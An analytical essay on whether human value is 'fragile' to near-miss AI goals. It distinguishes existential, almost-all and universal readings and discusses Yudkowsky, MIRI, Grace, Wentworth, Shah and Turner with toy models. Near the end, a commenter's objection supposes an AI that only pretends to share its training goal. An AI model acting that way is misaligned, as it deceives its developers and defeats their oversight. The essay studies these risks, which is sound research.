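# Is Human Value Fragile to Some Small Errors or to Nearly All? Two Readings of the Claim About Near-Miss Goals

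## Some small errors or nearly all of them: the two claims

Value fragility is a claim from the study of risks from artificial intelligence. It is the claim that an agent powerful enough to shape the whole future would make that future almost worthless to people if its goals came close to human values but did not quite match them. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). The worry has some force because nobody knows how to write human values down exactly or train them into a machine without error.

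"Small errors in an agent's goals are ruinous" can mean that some small errors are ruinous or that nearly all of them are. The first claim is fairly modest, while the second is alarming and also incomplete until someone specifies how likely the different errors are.

### Scores, searches and losses

A utility function gives each outcome a score, with higher scores for the outcomes an agent prefers. An agent might give no ice cream a 0, vanilla a 5 and chocolate an 8. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matter. Here, the gap between vanilla and chocolate is 60% as large as the gap between no ice cream and vanilla. *Utility function*, an introductory article on the Alignment Forum, explains that doubling every score or adding 5 to each doesn't change the agent's choices. More generally, one can multiply all the scores by any positive number and add any constant to them, according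 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The Celsius scale's values of 0 for freezing water and 100 for boiling water are arbitrary in the same way.

Let U stand for human values, pretending for now that people share one coherent set of them. The best attainable outcome scores 1 and a worthless one scores 0. We can interpret the scores in between using gambles. *No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay on how good the long-run future could get, sets the zero of value at near-term extinction. It defines a near-best future as more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and extinction is better than getting the other one for certain. By the same logic, people should give up an outcome with U = 0.01 for a 2% chance of the best, which is roughly what "worth almost nothing" means. A future full of misery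 could score below 0.

Optimizing a utility function means searching for the option with the highest score. The optimization is strong when the search covers a very large set of options and reliably finds the highest-scoring one. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) represent optimizing power with a parameter, k. At k = 0, the agent doesn't change the probability of any outcome. As k grows, probability concentrates on the outcomes with the highest scores. In one version, the probability of an outcome x is proportional to p(x) · exp(k · G(x)), where p(x) is its probability beforehand and G is the agent's goal.

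Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. People score the four possible settings 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns and loses time) and 0 (both turn and crash). The agent's goal matches the first three scores but gives the crash a 1. The four settings start out equally likely, so the crash has a 25% chance at k = 0. Its chance rises to about 70% at k = 10 and more than 99% at k = 50. The error in the goal is the same at every k, but only a powerful search makes the crash nearly certain.

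A near-miss goal is a goal G that differs from U by a small amount. In symbols, 0 < d(G, U) ≤ e, where e is a small number and d is some stated measure of distance (people disagree about which measure is right, and a lot depends on it). Both goals have to be on the same scale before anyone compares them, or else doubling every score would count as an error. The loss of G is the share of attainable value that goes missing when a strong optimizer pursues it:

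L(G) = 1 − U(x), where x is the outcome with the highest score on G.

Loss depends only on which setting G ranks first. At the junction, G is right about three of the four settings, but its loss is still 1 because it ranks the crash first and people give the crash a 0. A goal that ranked "both trains straight" first would have a loss of 0, even if its scores for the other three settings were badly wrong.

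### Three readings of the claim

Pick a value of e, and count a loss as near total if it is at least 0.99. The exact cut-off makes no difference to the logic. The fragility claim can then take three forms:

- The existential reading: at least one near-miss goal has a near-total loss. There is a G with 0 < d(G, U) ≤ e and L(G) ≥ 0.99.
- The almost-all reading: under a stated probability distribution m over the near-miss goals, the share with a near-total loss is itself close to 1. For instance, m(L(G) ≥ 0.99) ≥ 0.99.
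- The universal reading: every near-miss goal has a near-total loss. L(G) ≥ 0.99 for all G with 0 < d(G, U) ≤ e.

The distribution m assigns a probability to each near-miss goal, or to each range of them. It might, for example, describe how often a certain training process would end up with each one. The distribution is necessary because infinitely many goals usually lie close to U, and "nearly all" of an infinite collection has no meaning until its members are weighted. Here 99 in 100 is enough to count as "nearly all", whereas in much of mathematics "almost all" often allows only exceptions with a total weight of exactly zero (almost all real numbers are irrational, for instance).

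The universal reading is false in nearly any setting one can think of. In the junction example, lowering the 0.7 in the human scores to 0.69 gives a goal that is wrong but still sends both trains straight on, so nothing is lost. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short undated research note, makes a related point about smooth goals. If human values are shaped like a bowl, with the best outcome at the bottom, changing the bowl slightly moves the bottom only slightly. The existential and almost-all readings remain open to debate.

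Both of them also change with the scope of e. Someone might hold a reading for one fixed e, say 0.1, or for every e, however small, and these are very different commitments. If ruinous goals exist at a distance of 0.1 but none exist within 0.01, then engineers who cut their error tenfold are safe. If ruinous goals exist at every distance, no accuracy short of perfection rules them out. (To hold the almost-all reading for every e, one also needs a distribution for every e.)

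A short proof in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) illustrates how the fixed and the unrestricted versions can differ in truth value. Suppose that the scores on G and on U differ by at most e for every option the agent could choose. Then the loss is at most 2e, because G can overrate the chosen option by no more than e and underrate the best option by no more than e. With e = 0.5, this bound allows total ruin. With e = 0.01, the loss cannot exceed 0.02, so on this measure the existential reading fails once e is small. The guarantee requires the error to be small for every option, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the options that optimization reaches.

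For any given e, the almost-all reading implies the existential one, because if 99% of the probability falls on ruinous near-miss goals, at least one such goal exists. The universal reading implies both, provided there are any near-miss goals. None of the reverse implications holds.

People already make this distinction in ordinary speech. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, discusses a sturdy concrete block with one weak spot. If it is dropped on a particular corner, at just the right angle and with exactly the right force, a chain reaction breaks it, but nobody would call the block fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass is fragile even if it would survive one peculiar kind of drop. On the view Vetter develops, an object is fragile if it breaks in many of the possible cases, not necessarily all. "Breakable" is weaker and requires only one relevant case of breaking,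 as Gasparri (2021) observes in *Proportional dispositional predicates*. By that standard, the existential reading only makes human value breakable. But "many" is also weaker than "almost all", so a person could call human value fragile in the everyday sense and still reject the almost-all reading.

### Ten components, one of them missing

Suppose that human value has ten components, things like freedom, friendship and novelty. Two of them are critical, meaning that the absence of either one alone removes almost all value. To keep the sums easy, let it remove all of it. The other eight each contribute an eighth of the rest:

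U = a · b · (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₈) / 8

Here a and b are the critical components, and every component ranges from 0 (absent) to 1 (as good as possible). Forethought similarly describes the future's value as a product of several factors, in which one very low factor makes the total low however high the others are.

Now suppose an agent makes an omission error: it learns nine of the components perfectly and misses one completely. Because the agent is a strong optimizer with limited resources, it spends nothing on the missing component, which drops to 0. If that component is an ordinary one, the loss is 1/8. People would regret it, but most of what they care about would still be there. If the component is critical, the loss is 1.

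Each omission drops one component out of ten, so we can treat all ten omissions as equally small errors. Two of them are ruinous, which makes the existential reading true, and the other eight are not, which makes the universal reading false. If the agent is equally likely to omit any of the ten components, the chance of ruin is 20%, so the almost-all reading is also false. The average loss is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3.

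Now suppose that only the distribution changes. If the critical components are hard to measure, and training goes wrong mainly on things that are hard to measure, so that the missing component is a critical one 99 times in 100, then the almost-all reading is true. If the developers instead check the two critical components with special care and never miss them, the chance of ruin is 0. The existential reading is still true in that case, because the ruinous goals lie a small distance from U even though training never produces them.

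Human values, the list of possible errors and the measure of distance are the same in all three cases. So the almost-all reading must be a claim about both human values and whatever process makes the errors.

### From existence to probability

Anyone who forecasts a catastrophe from nearly aligned AI needs to know how probable the ruinous departures from human values are. An existence claim does not give that probability, because even if a ruinous near-miss goal exists, the chance of getting one could be 99%, 20%, one in a billion or zero. Sienicki and Sienicki make much the same point about flawed criteria for choosing a policy. If at least one of the top-scoring policies is unacceptable, the criterion may be defective, but this is "not a prediction that the deployed system will choose that policy".

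A forecaster also can't take the number from claims about goals in general. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. They deliberately leave it informal and take no position on whether it is true. Even if it is, near-miss goals might be such a small share of all possible goals that every one of them could be an exception. The supporting argument they lay out does start from imperfect attempts to specify human values, but it doesn't quantify how close those attempts come.

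Existence claims are instead useful for checking guarantees. Suppose a laboratory certifies an agent as safe because its goal has passed some test of closeness to human values. The certificate is sound only if every goal that could pass the test is safe, so a single ruinous goal that could pass invalidates it, however unlikely that goal is. Cross and colleagues similarly suppose that researchers deploy any agent whose goal meets a stated accuracy condition, and ask whether a catastrophic goal can meet it.

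The failure of the almost-all reading is little comfort, because a 90% chance of ruin refutes it as surely as a 20% chance does. *Formalizing the fragility of values* makes an intermediate claim that, of the approximations to human values that AI systems would end up with, a non-trivial fraction would be catastrophic under a plausible amount of optimization and a non-trivial fraction would turn out well. This is stronger than the existential reading and much weaker than the almost-all one. It depends on a distribution over errors as much as the almost-all reading does, and "non-trivial" could mean anything from a few percent to nearly everything.

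## What the founding texts say and what their thought experiments show

Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile* as a blog post, and most of it is conclusion. By his own estimate, the full defence runs through 75% of his earlier posts on the same blog. His thesis is that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it grows out of a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals.)

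He applies this to any future without that inheritance, which sounds like the universal reading. But a near-miss goal may well have detailed inheritance from human morals, since it gets nearly all of them right. Whether it does depends on how much detail the thesis requires. If only a perfect copy will do, every near-miss goal fails under the thesis. If a copy with a few flaws can pass, the thesis makes good copying necessary for a good future but leaves open how many near-miss goals fail.

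Yudkowsky rules out the universal reading later in the essay. He supports the existential reading when he writes that human value has more than one dimension whose loss would by itself make the future worthless, but he adds that "not every single blow will shatter all value". His closing warning is limited in the same way. Values shatter if someone touches them "too hard in the wrong dimension", so a light touch, or a touch somewhere else, might do no harm.

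Two other passages sound more like the almost-all reading because they make claims about probabilities and proportions. If the chain of inheritance from human morals breaks, he expects the future to look dull and pointless "with very high probability". He also thinks that the "vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" (agents that choose whatever gives the highest average score on their goal) would explore for a while and then keep repeating the best option they had found. But these claims concern agents whose goals have lost their connection to human values or never had one, and his standard example, a machine whose only goal is paperclips, isn't a near miss.

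### Three futures with one thing missing

Yudkowsky imagines three minds to show that some single errors are ruinous. The first has almost the whole of human value but no boredom, meaning the desire not to keep doing the same thing. It finds one highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. The second knows which feelings people enjoy most but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them. It feels as if it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The third has every human value except the value of subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't quite know whether the third mind is possible, because he is still somewhat confused about consciousness.

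Each of these minds makes one omission error and then optimizes whatever is left. A toy version of the boredom case shows how that can lose nearly all the value. Suppose there is room for 1,000 experiences, chosen from thousands of different ones. The best is worth 1 to people and each of the others is worth 0.9, but every repeat of an experience is worth half as much as the time before. The best plan is 1,000 different experiences, worth about 900 in total. A mind without boredom has the top experience 1,000 times. It values this at 1,000, but people would value it at 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never reaches 2. The loss is about 99.8%, and it approaches 100% as the room for experiences grows.

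If the mind instead has a little boredom, so that each repeat loses 1% of its worth rather than 50%, it has the top experience 11 times and then moves on to 989 others, because a twelfth repetition would be worth less than 0.9 to it. The total loss is under 1%. (If each repeat lost only 0.01%, the mind would never move on.) So in this example, leaving boredom out is ruinous, but getting its strength wrong by a factor of 50 is nearly harmless. Other numbers would give other results, but the example is a reason not to assume that what holds for omission errors also holds for weighting errors.

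The thought experiments also require a judgement that what remains is nearly worthless. By the gamble test, anyone who gives the endless replay a score of 0.01 should be willing to swap it for a 2% chance of the best future and a 98% chance of extinction. Such a swap seems reasonable for the universe with nobody in it, since most of what people dread about extinction has already happened there. It's less obviously reasonable for a universe full of bliss, a kind of future some people endorse. Still, the existential reading requires only one of the three cases to succeed, if leaving out one component counts as a small departure.

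To get from "more than one" to "nearly all", one would also have to count the small errors that don't destroy the value of the future. The 2009 essay doesn't list them. But in *Complexity of value*, an article he last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher William Frankena's list of 18 things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The three thought experiments roughly match the entries for consciousness, novelty and truth. The list also includes self-expression, health and strength, and good reputation, and it's hard to believe that a future lacking only good reputation would be worthless.

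Suppose exactly three of the 18 entries are critical. A designer who forgot one entry at random would ruin the future one time in six, and one who forgot five would ruin it about 65% of the time. So a few critical entries can make failure likely if the designer forgets enough of the list, though a list missing five of its 18 entries is no longer very close to human values.

### Nine digits out of ten

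The boldest wording is in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, summarised its views in 2013. MIRI argues that a goal system that is 90% right doesn't give you 90% of the value, any more than dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number gets you someone who is 90% similar to him.

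There are 90 ways to get exactly one digit of a ten-digit phone number wrong, because each digit has nine wrong alternatives. Dialling any of the 90 wrong numbers reaches a stranger or nobody, so it doesn't matter which mistakes are more common. If human value works like that, the universal reading is true, at least for errors as large as one digit.

In its next sentence, though, MIRI claims only that there are "multiple dimensions" of value such that losing one would eliminate almost all value from the future, which is the existential reading again. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, a community-written entry, pairs the telephone comparison with an even weaker claim, that losing a small part of our values "could lead to" results that most people would find unacceptable. An unacceptable future might still have a good deal of value.

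Phone numbers are fragile because they are labels. Two people with similar numbers have no more in common than any other two people. One reader on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, pointed out that a phone book is different, because if one number in ten is lost, 90% of the book is intact. The ten-component example from earlier combines the two, with two critical components that act like digits and eight ordinary ones that act like entries in the book. The dispute is about whether human value is more like the number or the book, so the analogy can't settle it. The analogy does illustrate that 90% accuracy needn't deliver 90% of the value, but this is a modest point, since it would still be true if the average near-miss goal delivered 70% of the value.

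Some readers did take the claim to be universal. In another LessWrong discussion, one commenter wrote that any small variation in human values would make the world valueless. A second commenter strongly doubted this was true of "literally any small change". The reply was that when people call a change in preferences insignificant, they usually mean one that is morally fatal. The second commenter thought this was probably right but that it didn't answer the doubt, which was about "the literal universally quantified statement".

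MIRI gives one example of its own, an alien species that shares almost all of human value but has a much lower setting for boredom. The aliens might spend most of their computing power on replaying a single peak experience "with slightly different pixel colors". Their values differ from ours in only one setting out of many, which is a small difference if we count settings. But it might be a large difference if we also consider how much lower that setting is. The aliens may also have a different idea of variety, if a change of pixel colours is enough to satisfy them.

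MIRI also compares building a safe AI to clearing a threshold rather than making a series of 10% improvements. If a goal can clear the threshold without being perfect, some errors are small enough to tolerate. This is hard to reconcile with the universal reading, and the existential reading may also fail once the errors are small enough.

### When small differences in intention might not matter

MIRI makes one exception to its warnings, for an AI that works out its goals by studying people. If programmers instead write down a list of things that seem good, MIRI expects that to end badly however nice the list sounds. It predicts, for example, that an AI with the goal of making people happy would just turn their pleasure centres up to maximum. Under the other approach, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, the AI models how people make decisions and works out what they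 would want if they knew everything the AI knew and understood their own minds. If this succeeds, MIRI writes, then "small variances in essentially good intentions may not matter much". MIRI would still hope for about the same expected value from two projects that both did it correctly, even if one had researchers who were 20% nicer and kinder.

The researchers give the machine a procedure for finding out what people value, rather than giving it their own values, so two teams with slightly different values can write the same procedure. A searchable phone directory tolerates small errors in a similar way. Someone who types "Yudkowski" will probably still find the right person, while someone who gets a digit wrong on a keypad won't.

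This exception covers only differences between the people who build the AI, and only if they get the procedure right. A mistake in the procedure could still lead to a very different goal, for example if the AI took whatever people click on as evidence of what they would want on reflection. The exception is also compatible with final goals being extremely fragile, because the two projects do equally well only by arriving at much the same goal.

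### A thousand bytes of happiness

One remark does suggest that nearly any change to human values would make the outcome much worse. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky imagines an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that is 1,000 bytes long, about as long as a paragraph of plain text. If someone begins to mutate the specification, he writes, the value an AI would create from it "falls off rapidly". An AI with only 950 bytes of the specification may create 0% of the value rather than 95%.

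In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith acknowledges the researcher Katja Grace's objection that the missing pieces in the 2009 thought experiments are rather specific kinds of small difference. But he thinks Yudkowsky at times seems to extend the point to many kinds of subtle change, and he cites the remark about mutation as an example.

The word "mutate" supports Carlsmith's interpretation, since a mutation can happen anywhere in the text, but the illustration doesn't. Yudkowsky says only that the 950-byte AI *may* create no value, and his example repeats the third thought experiment from 2009: the AI understands everything about a life well lived except that such a life needs a conscious observer. If the missing 50 bytes are the ones about consciousness, losing them is a disaster, but it doesn't follow that losing a different 50 would be.

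How quickly value falls off also depends on how someone writes the specification. Suppose a programmer stores three copies of the 1,000 bytes and has the AI take a majority vote on each byte. Human values haven't changed, but now a mutation to any single byte has no effect. Even without this redundancy, a byte might settle only something minor, such as how loud the music should be at weddings. So the claim about mutation needs both a particular way of writing values down and a distribution over changes to the text, and Yudkowsky doesn't specify either.

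### Random goals and near misses

The 1,000-byte remark comes from an article about a different claim, complexity of value, which may be one reason people confuse the two. Complexity of value is the thesis that human values take a lot of information to describe. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. Yudkowsky illustrates the thesis with a conversation about what counts as worthwhile happiness. An AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more, a human in a simulated world. Each correction brings up something people want that the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

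He also argues that clever attempts to reduce all this to one principle will probably fail, because most long strings of data have no shorter description. He notes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes will compress to 990 bytes (the true share is at most about 1 in 2⁸⁰). He lists fragility as a further proposition.

Complexity and fragility can each occur without the other. A thousand unrelated preferences whose values add up would be very complex, but forgetting 5% of them would lose only about 5% of the total value. A ten-digit phone number contains only about 33 bits of information, yet one wrong digit makes it useless. So evidence that human values are complex isn't by itself evidence that they are fragile.

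Complexity does support a claim about goals drawn at random, which MIRI states separately from fragility. MIRI says that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function wouldn't do anything worthwhile with the galaxy, because it would be unlikely to end up by chance wanting a diverse civilization of sentient beings leading interesting lives.

Even if almost all random goals were worthless, the near misses could all be wonderful. In the 1,000-byte example, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and about 2⁶⁸² of them differ from the exact specification in 50 bytes or fewer. If every string is equally likely, the chance of drawing one that close is about 1 in 2⁷³¹⁸.

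Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) is also mostly about complexity. Friendly AI was his term for a self-improving AI that reliably leads to a good outcome, and he argues against people who think a simple design would be enough. He concludes that the problem is "solvable, but not simply or trivially so", and recommends that an AI learn human values in detail as a starting point for further reflection. In the abstract of a longer version, he warns that abandoning inheritance from human value would yield worthless futures. That is a much bigger mistake than getting a small part of the inheritance wrong.

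Commenters on the 2009 essay noticed the missing distribution straight away. One objected that "vast majority" needs an appropriate measure, meaning a rule for how much weight each possible agent gets. If two equally probable mutations compete and one drives the other extinct, this commenter argued, the winner should get far more weight. Another complained that the central claim wasn't properly defined, and said that defining it would mean specifying an enumeration of the possible utility functions and then claiming that a small random sample from it would be dull. This commenter thought that might well be true if the enumeration listed the shortest functions first. Such a list gives the claim about random goals a definite meaning, but it favours simple goals such as making paperclips and gives very little weight to anything as long as a nearly complete description of human values.

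A third commenter addressed the central issue in the fragility claim when replying to Wei Dai, who had sorted human values by how likely they were to survive in different futures. The commenter argued that it doesn't matter how many values survive if losing a single critical one is enough to ruin everything, then added, "Do we have such critical values? Maybe, maybe not".

In the same thread, Yudkowsky compared his task to explaining why someone's randomly chosen lottery ticket won't win: "big space, small target, poor aim". The comparison works well for random goals, which miss mostly because the space is so large. But a near-miss goal usually comes from someone who has aimed quite well, so the chance of success depends on how big the target is compared with a typical miss. The three thought experiments indicate that some shots close to the centre fail, but not how many.

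Yudkowsky came closer to stating a distribution in another comment, where he rated how likely other minds are to share certain human traits. For an evolved alien species, he rated the odds of something like pleasure and pain as high, human-style boredom as medium and a sense of humour as low. For a paperclip maximizer that came out of self-improving code or foolish programming, his ratings were medium, low and low. So he thought the odds depend on the process that makes the mind. But he was rating the odds that an alien or a paperclip maximizer would happen to have a human trait, which could be very different from the odds that a serious attempt to copy human values would lose one.

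The AI researcher Ben Goertzel combined the two claims in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), whose title uses MIRI's earlier name. He complained that he couldn't find a clear argument for catastrophe, so he constructed one. In his version, an advanced AI without a provably safe design would probably have an architecture "drawn from the vast majority of mind-architectures" that don't fit well enough with the "complex, fragile human value system" to keep people happy and alive. Goertzel thinks the argument makes sense given its premises, which he doesn't accept. The probability comes from treating the AI as a draw from all possible minds, most of which would have goals unlike ours whether or not human value is fragile. If developers have already got the AI's goals nearly right, it isn't a draw from all possible minds, and the argument needs a different probability.

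## What counts as a small departure from human values

In a 2019 post, Katja Grace complained that the standard examples of near misses, such as futures without boredom or consciousness, all leave out one human value completely. Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces also learns an imperfect concept of a face, but its version will usually still look very much like one. Grace guessed that learned values would go wrong in this milder way. Carlsmith quotes a version of the argument in which a face without a nose looks wrong at once, but face-generating systems don't tend to make that kind of mistake.

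This claim is about which errors a process tends to produce. If it's right, it counts against the almost-all reading for learned goals, but not against the existential reading.

One commenter answered that human values may have many more critical pieces than the usual examples suggest. The commenter had tried to define an AI whose goal was "fulfilling human requests" and found all three words hard to pin down. They also doubted that learning avoids omissions. To learn values from human behaviour, a system needs assumptions about which behaviour reflects people's values and which is a mistake. If those assumptions leave out something important, the learned goal may too, though this doesn't show how often that would happen.

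### Two goods and one budget

A small example shows how different the two kinds of error can be. Suppose people care about two goods, x and y, and a fixed supply of resources has to pay for both, so that x + y = 1. The value of the outcome is the square root of x times y. The best division is half and half, which has a value of 0.5. Doubling the formula puts the best outcome at 1:

U = 2√(xy)

The two goods matter equally here. An agent that cares about both but gives x a weight of w will instead maximize

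G = x^w · y^(1−w)

We can find the division the agent chooses by maximizing the logarithm of G, which peaks at the same division as G. This logarithm is w ln(x) + (1 − w) ln(1 − x). Its slope is zero where w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x), which gives x = w. The agent therefore spends on each good in proportion to the weight it gives that good.

| Weight on x | Resources for x and y | Share of attainable value kept |
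|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 99.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 20% |
| 1 (y omitted) | 1 and 0 | 0% |

An agent whose weights are off by 0.05 loses only half a percent of the value. Even an agent that thinks x is 99 times as important as y keeps about a fifth of it. To lose 99% of the value without leaving y out, an agent would have to give y a weight of about 1/40,000.

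Whether omitting y is a small departure depends on how one measures departures. If we count missing terms, the agent that omits y has made one error, and the agent with a weight of 0.99 has made none. If we compare weights instead, omitting y is as large a departure as possible, because it moves the weight on x from 0.5 to 1. On that measure, the ruinous goal isn't a near miss, and the goals that are close to U do well.

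An omission can still be small when measured by weight, however. Suppose there are ten equally important goods, value is the tenth root of their product, and distance is the total weight an error moves from some goods to others. Omitting one good moves a weight of 0.1 and destroys all the value. An agent that takes 0.02 from each of five goods and gives 0.02 to each of the other five also moves 0.1 in total, but it keeps 98% of the value. With a hundred equally important goods, omitting one would move only 0.01 and still destroy all the value.

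One could instead measure distance by ratios, so that halving a weight counts as the same size of error whether the weight was 0.5 or 0.001. Leaving a value out entirely is then an infinitely large error, because repeated halving never reduces a weight to zero. Two people who measure distance differently could therefore agree about what each of these agents would do and still disagree about whether any near-miss goal is ruinous.

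### When an omission isn't ruinous

The example makes omissions look as bad as possible because it multiplies the goods together. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* considers a case in which people care about happiness and beauty, and total value is the sum of the two amounts. Each extra unit of either takes twice as many resources as the last, with the limit set at 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best achievable outcome has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that cares only about happiness produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is 64% of the attainable value.

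Whether this agent makes things worse depends on how much of each good the world starts with. Value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts with 3 units of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts with 2.

As in the ten-component example, the agent puts no resources into what its goal leaves out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed more generally that a system whose goal depends on only some variables will often set the others to extreme values, and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of them. Carlsmith doesn't think this is enough for a formal argument for fragility. It applies to goals that leave something out, so it doesn't cover weighting errors. Even for omissions, the happiness and beauty example shows that an agent can push a variable people care about to its minimum and still deliver most of the value.

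The loss from omitting a component of value depends on how the components combine. Forethought illustrates the multiplicative case with six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but because of the 0.03 their product is only 0.021. If all six factors scored 0.95, the product would be about 0.74, so small shortfalls spread across several factors reduce the total only moderately, even when the factors are multiplied.

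Neth distinguishes goals that omit features or weight them wrongly from another kind of error, in which the agent pursues something people don't care about because it usually accompanies something they do. For example, a school that cares about education might maximize test scores. The school's goal has nothing in common with what people value if we count terms, but the two may be very close if we check how well they agree across ordinary classrooms.

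### Close for a person, close for a machine

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought Grace had oversimplified the fragility argument by taking it to mean that any distance between a description and what is truly good would lose everything. Wentworth replied that there is no ready-made notion of distance. Two goals might be close together in terms of human concepts but far apart in a neural network's internal representation, or the other way round. Human value might not be very fragile if we measure distance by human concepts. But Wentworth was sure that it is fragile under many mathematically simple measures of distance, and nobody knows how to write down the human one.

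Yudkowsky's third thought experiment imagines a future with every human value except subjective experience. A machine that predicts only movement and speech would represent a conscious person and an unconscious duplicate with the same behaviour as the same object, so the distance between them would be zero. Most people, though, would think a universe full of the duplicates had lost nearly everything.

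Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that machine learning seems to be good at learning distances. Mathematically simple rules for recognizing images or speech would be fragile too, but learned systems do these tasks well. Shah attributed their strange errors on images to training data that isn't rich enough. In his view, a system that could touch and hear things and see the effects of its actions would learn concepts that let it understand the world much as people do.

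Wentworth agreed that machines would get very good at predicting images, but didn't think this was enough. A machine can predict very well using a learned measure of distance that differs from the human one. It also needs to judge which things are similar and which are different the way people do. Otherwise, it could treat two estimates of human values as nearly identical when the difference between them would be disastrous for us.

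They came close to agreement about trees. Shah predicted that a vision system with rich enough data would end up with roughly the human concept of a tree, though perhaps without the concept of a Christmas tree. Wentworth accepted this but didn't expect it to carry over to values, because nobody has a clear idea of what kind of thing values are. (Part of the remaining disagreement came from Shah predicting what would happen while Wentworth asked what anyone could verify.)

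Shah's argument weakens Wentworth's point about simple distances. If human value is fragile under some measure of distance that no training process resembles, we learn little from that about the goals that training produces. But a vision system's success at recognizing trees is only modest evidence that an AI can learn human values. People can correct a vision system when it mislabels a tree, but they can't check how an AI rates a future that nobody has seen.

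### What happens after the error

About a year later, Alex Turner, who also works on AI alignment, reviewed Grace's post and the discussion beneath it. Turner thought the participants were arguing about an underspecified claim. Fragility is sensitivity to disturbance, like a bridge's sensitivity to wind. Measuring it requires specifying what gets disturbed and how, which Turner calls the perturbations, and what happens next, which Turner calls the dynamics.

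The same error can have very different results under different dynamics. One of Turner's examples compares a maximizer with a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from a top fraction of its options instead of taking the best one. Suppose both agents omit y in the two-good example, and the quantilizer is equally likely to consider any division of the resources. The maximizer puts everything into x and keeps none of the value. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of divisions gives x between 0.9 and 1, and keeps about 41% of the value on average. If it picks from the top hundredth, it keeps about 13%.

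This example favors agents that don't try very hard, because even a random division of the resources would keep 79% of the value on average. A random arrangement of the matter in a galaxy would presumably be worth nothing, so a real-world quantilizer would need to pick from a much better set of options.

Turner also pointed out that it matters where the error enters. Changing a maximizer's finished goal is different from disturbing the training of a system that is still learning what people value. A small disturbance in training might leave the final goal unchanged or change it a lot, so an error that is small in the data may not be small in the goal.

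The surrounding society is also part of the dynamics. Turner imagined recommendation algorithms for posts and videos arriving in a society that already managed the effects of machine learning well. People might have given up less of their attention and kept firmer control of the future, even if the algorithms had the same flaws.

Grace had raised a similar doubt. Grace agreed that imperfect values would be a big problem if an AI took over the world suddenly, though not obviously one that would destroy all value. But if AI systems gradually became a large part of the world and people could still modify them, the outcome would depend on whether people corrected the errors faster than the systems gained influence. Grace noted that the world is already full of corporations, political contests and individuals out of line with broad human values, and that laws and social pressure keep them more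 or less in check. Even if some errors became permanent, the result might still be a utopia, though not the best one imaginable.

One commenter objected to this because they thought today's misaligned actors do limited damage only because none is much more powerful than the rest, and an AI stronger than most other actors combined wouldn't be limited in that way. Another objected that an AI might only pretend to share the goal its developers were training it towards. Training would then do nothing to keep its real goal close to theirs, so that goal could be far from human values. The second objection is a good one against Grace's optimism about AI, but it isn't evidence that near-miss goals are ruinous, because the AI it describes wouldn't have a near-miss goal.

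A comment by Steve Byrnes, which Turner thought people had underrated, suggested a way for even a very powerful AI with imperfect values to remain correctable. If the AI understood and respected people's wish to stay in control, it would presumably ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible. The errors in its other values would still exist, but people could put them right later. (This only moves the problem if the AI's idea of asking permission is itself slightly wrong, and a slight error there might or might not be serious.)

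Turner concluded that people talk past each other when they debate whether value is fragile. Someone who expects a single maximizer to take over quickly says yes, and someone who expects many limited AI systems and a slow transition says no, even if they agree about human values and about distance from them. Turner suggested splitting the debate into three questions. Which errors is value fragile to, for a given kind of optimizer? Which kinds of optimizer or society best withstand a given set of errors? And which systems will people build?

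### The question they agreed on

Wentworth replied that Turner's review was basically right but brought in too much about dynamics. Wentworth considers the fragility of value a useful idea because someone can study it once and apply the answer to many scenarios. They would first ask under which measures of distance human value is fragile, then work out which measure matters in a given scenario. If one AI takes over quickly, the relevant measure is probably the one implied by the AI's own concepts. In an economy of AI-run companies, outcomes with similar profits might count as close.

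Turner wasn't sure that this removed the dynamics, since something has to generate the errors. Wentworth answered that it doesn't matter how the errors arise as long as we know which ones they are. It turned out that Turner had been treating the agent's goal as the thing that changes and everything else as dynamics, including the kind of agent and the society around it.

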